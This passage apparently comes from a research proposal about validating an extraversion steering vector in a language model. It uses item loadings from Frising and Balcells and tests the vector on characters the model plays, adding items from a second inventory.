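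The public data from Frising and Balcells could supply loadings for ten extraversion items, five of them reverse-keyed. The researcher would first have to check that the character's name doesn't cancel the vector's effect the way the descriptions did, and then steer the model while it answers as each character. Frising and Balcells's vector predicts the total score on these same items, so the test should also include extraversion items from another inventory. The loadings for those items would come from new answers the model gives as the same characters.
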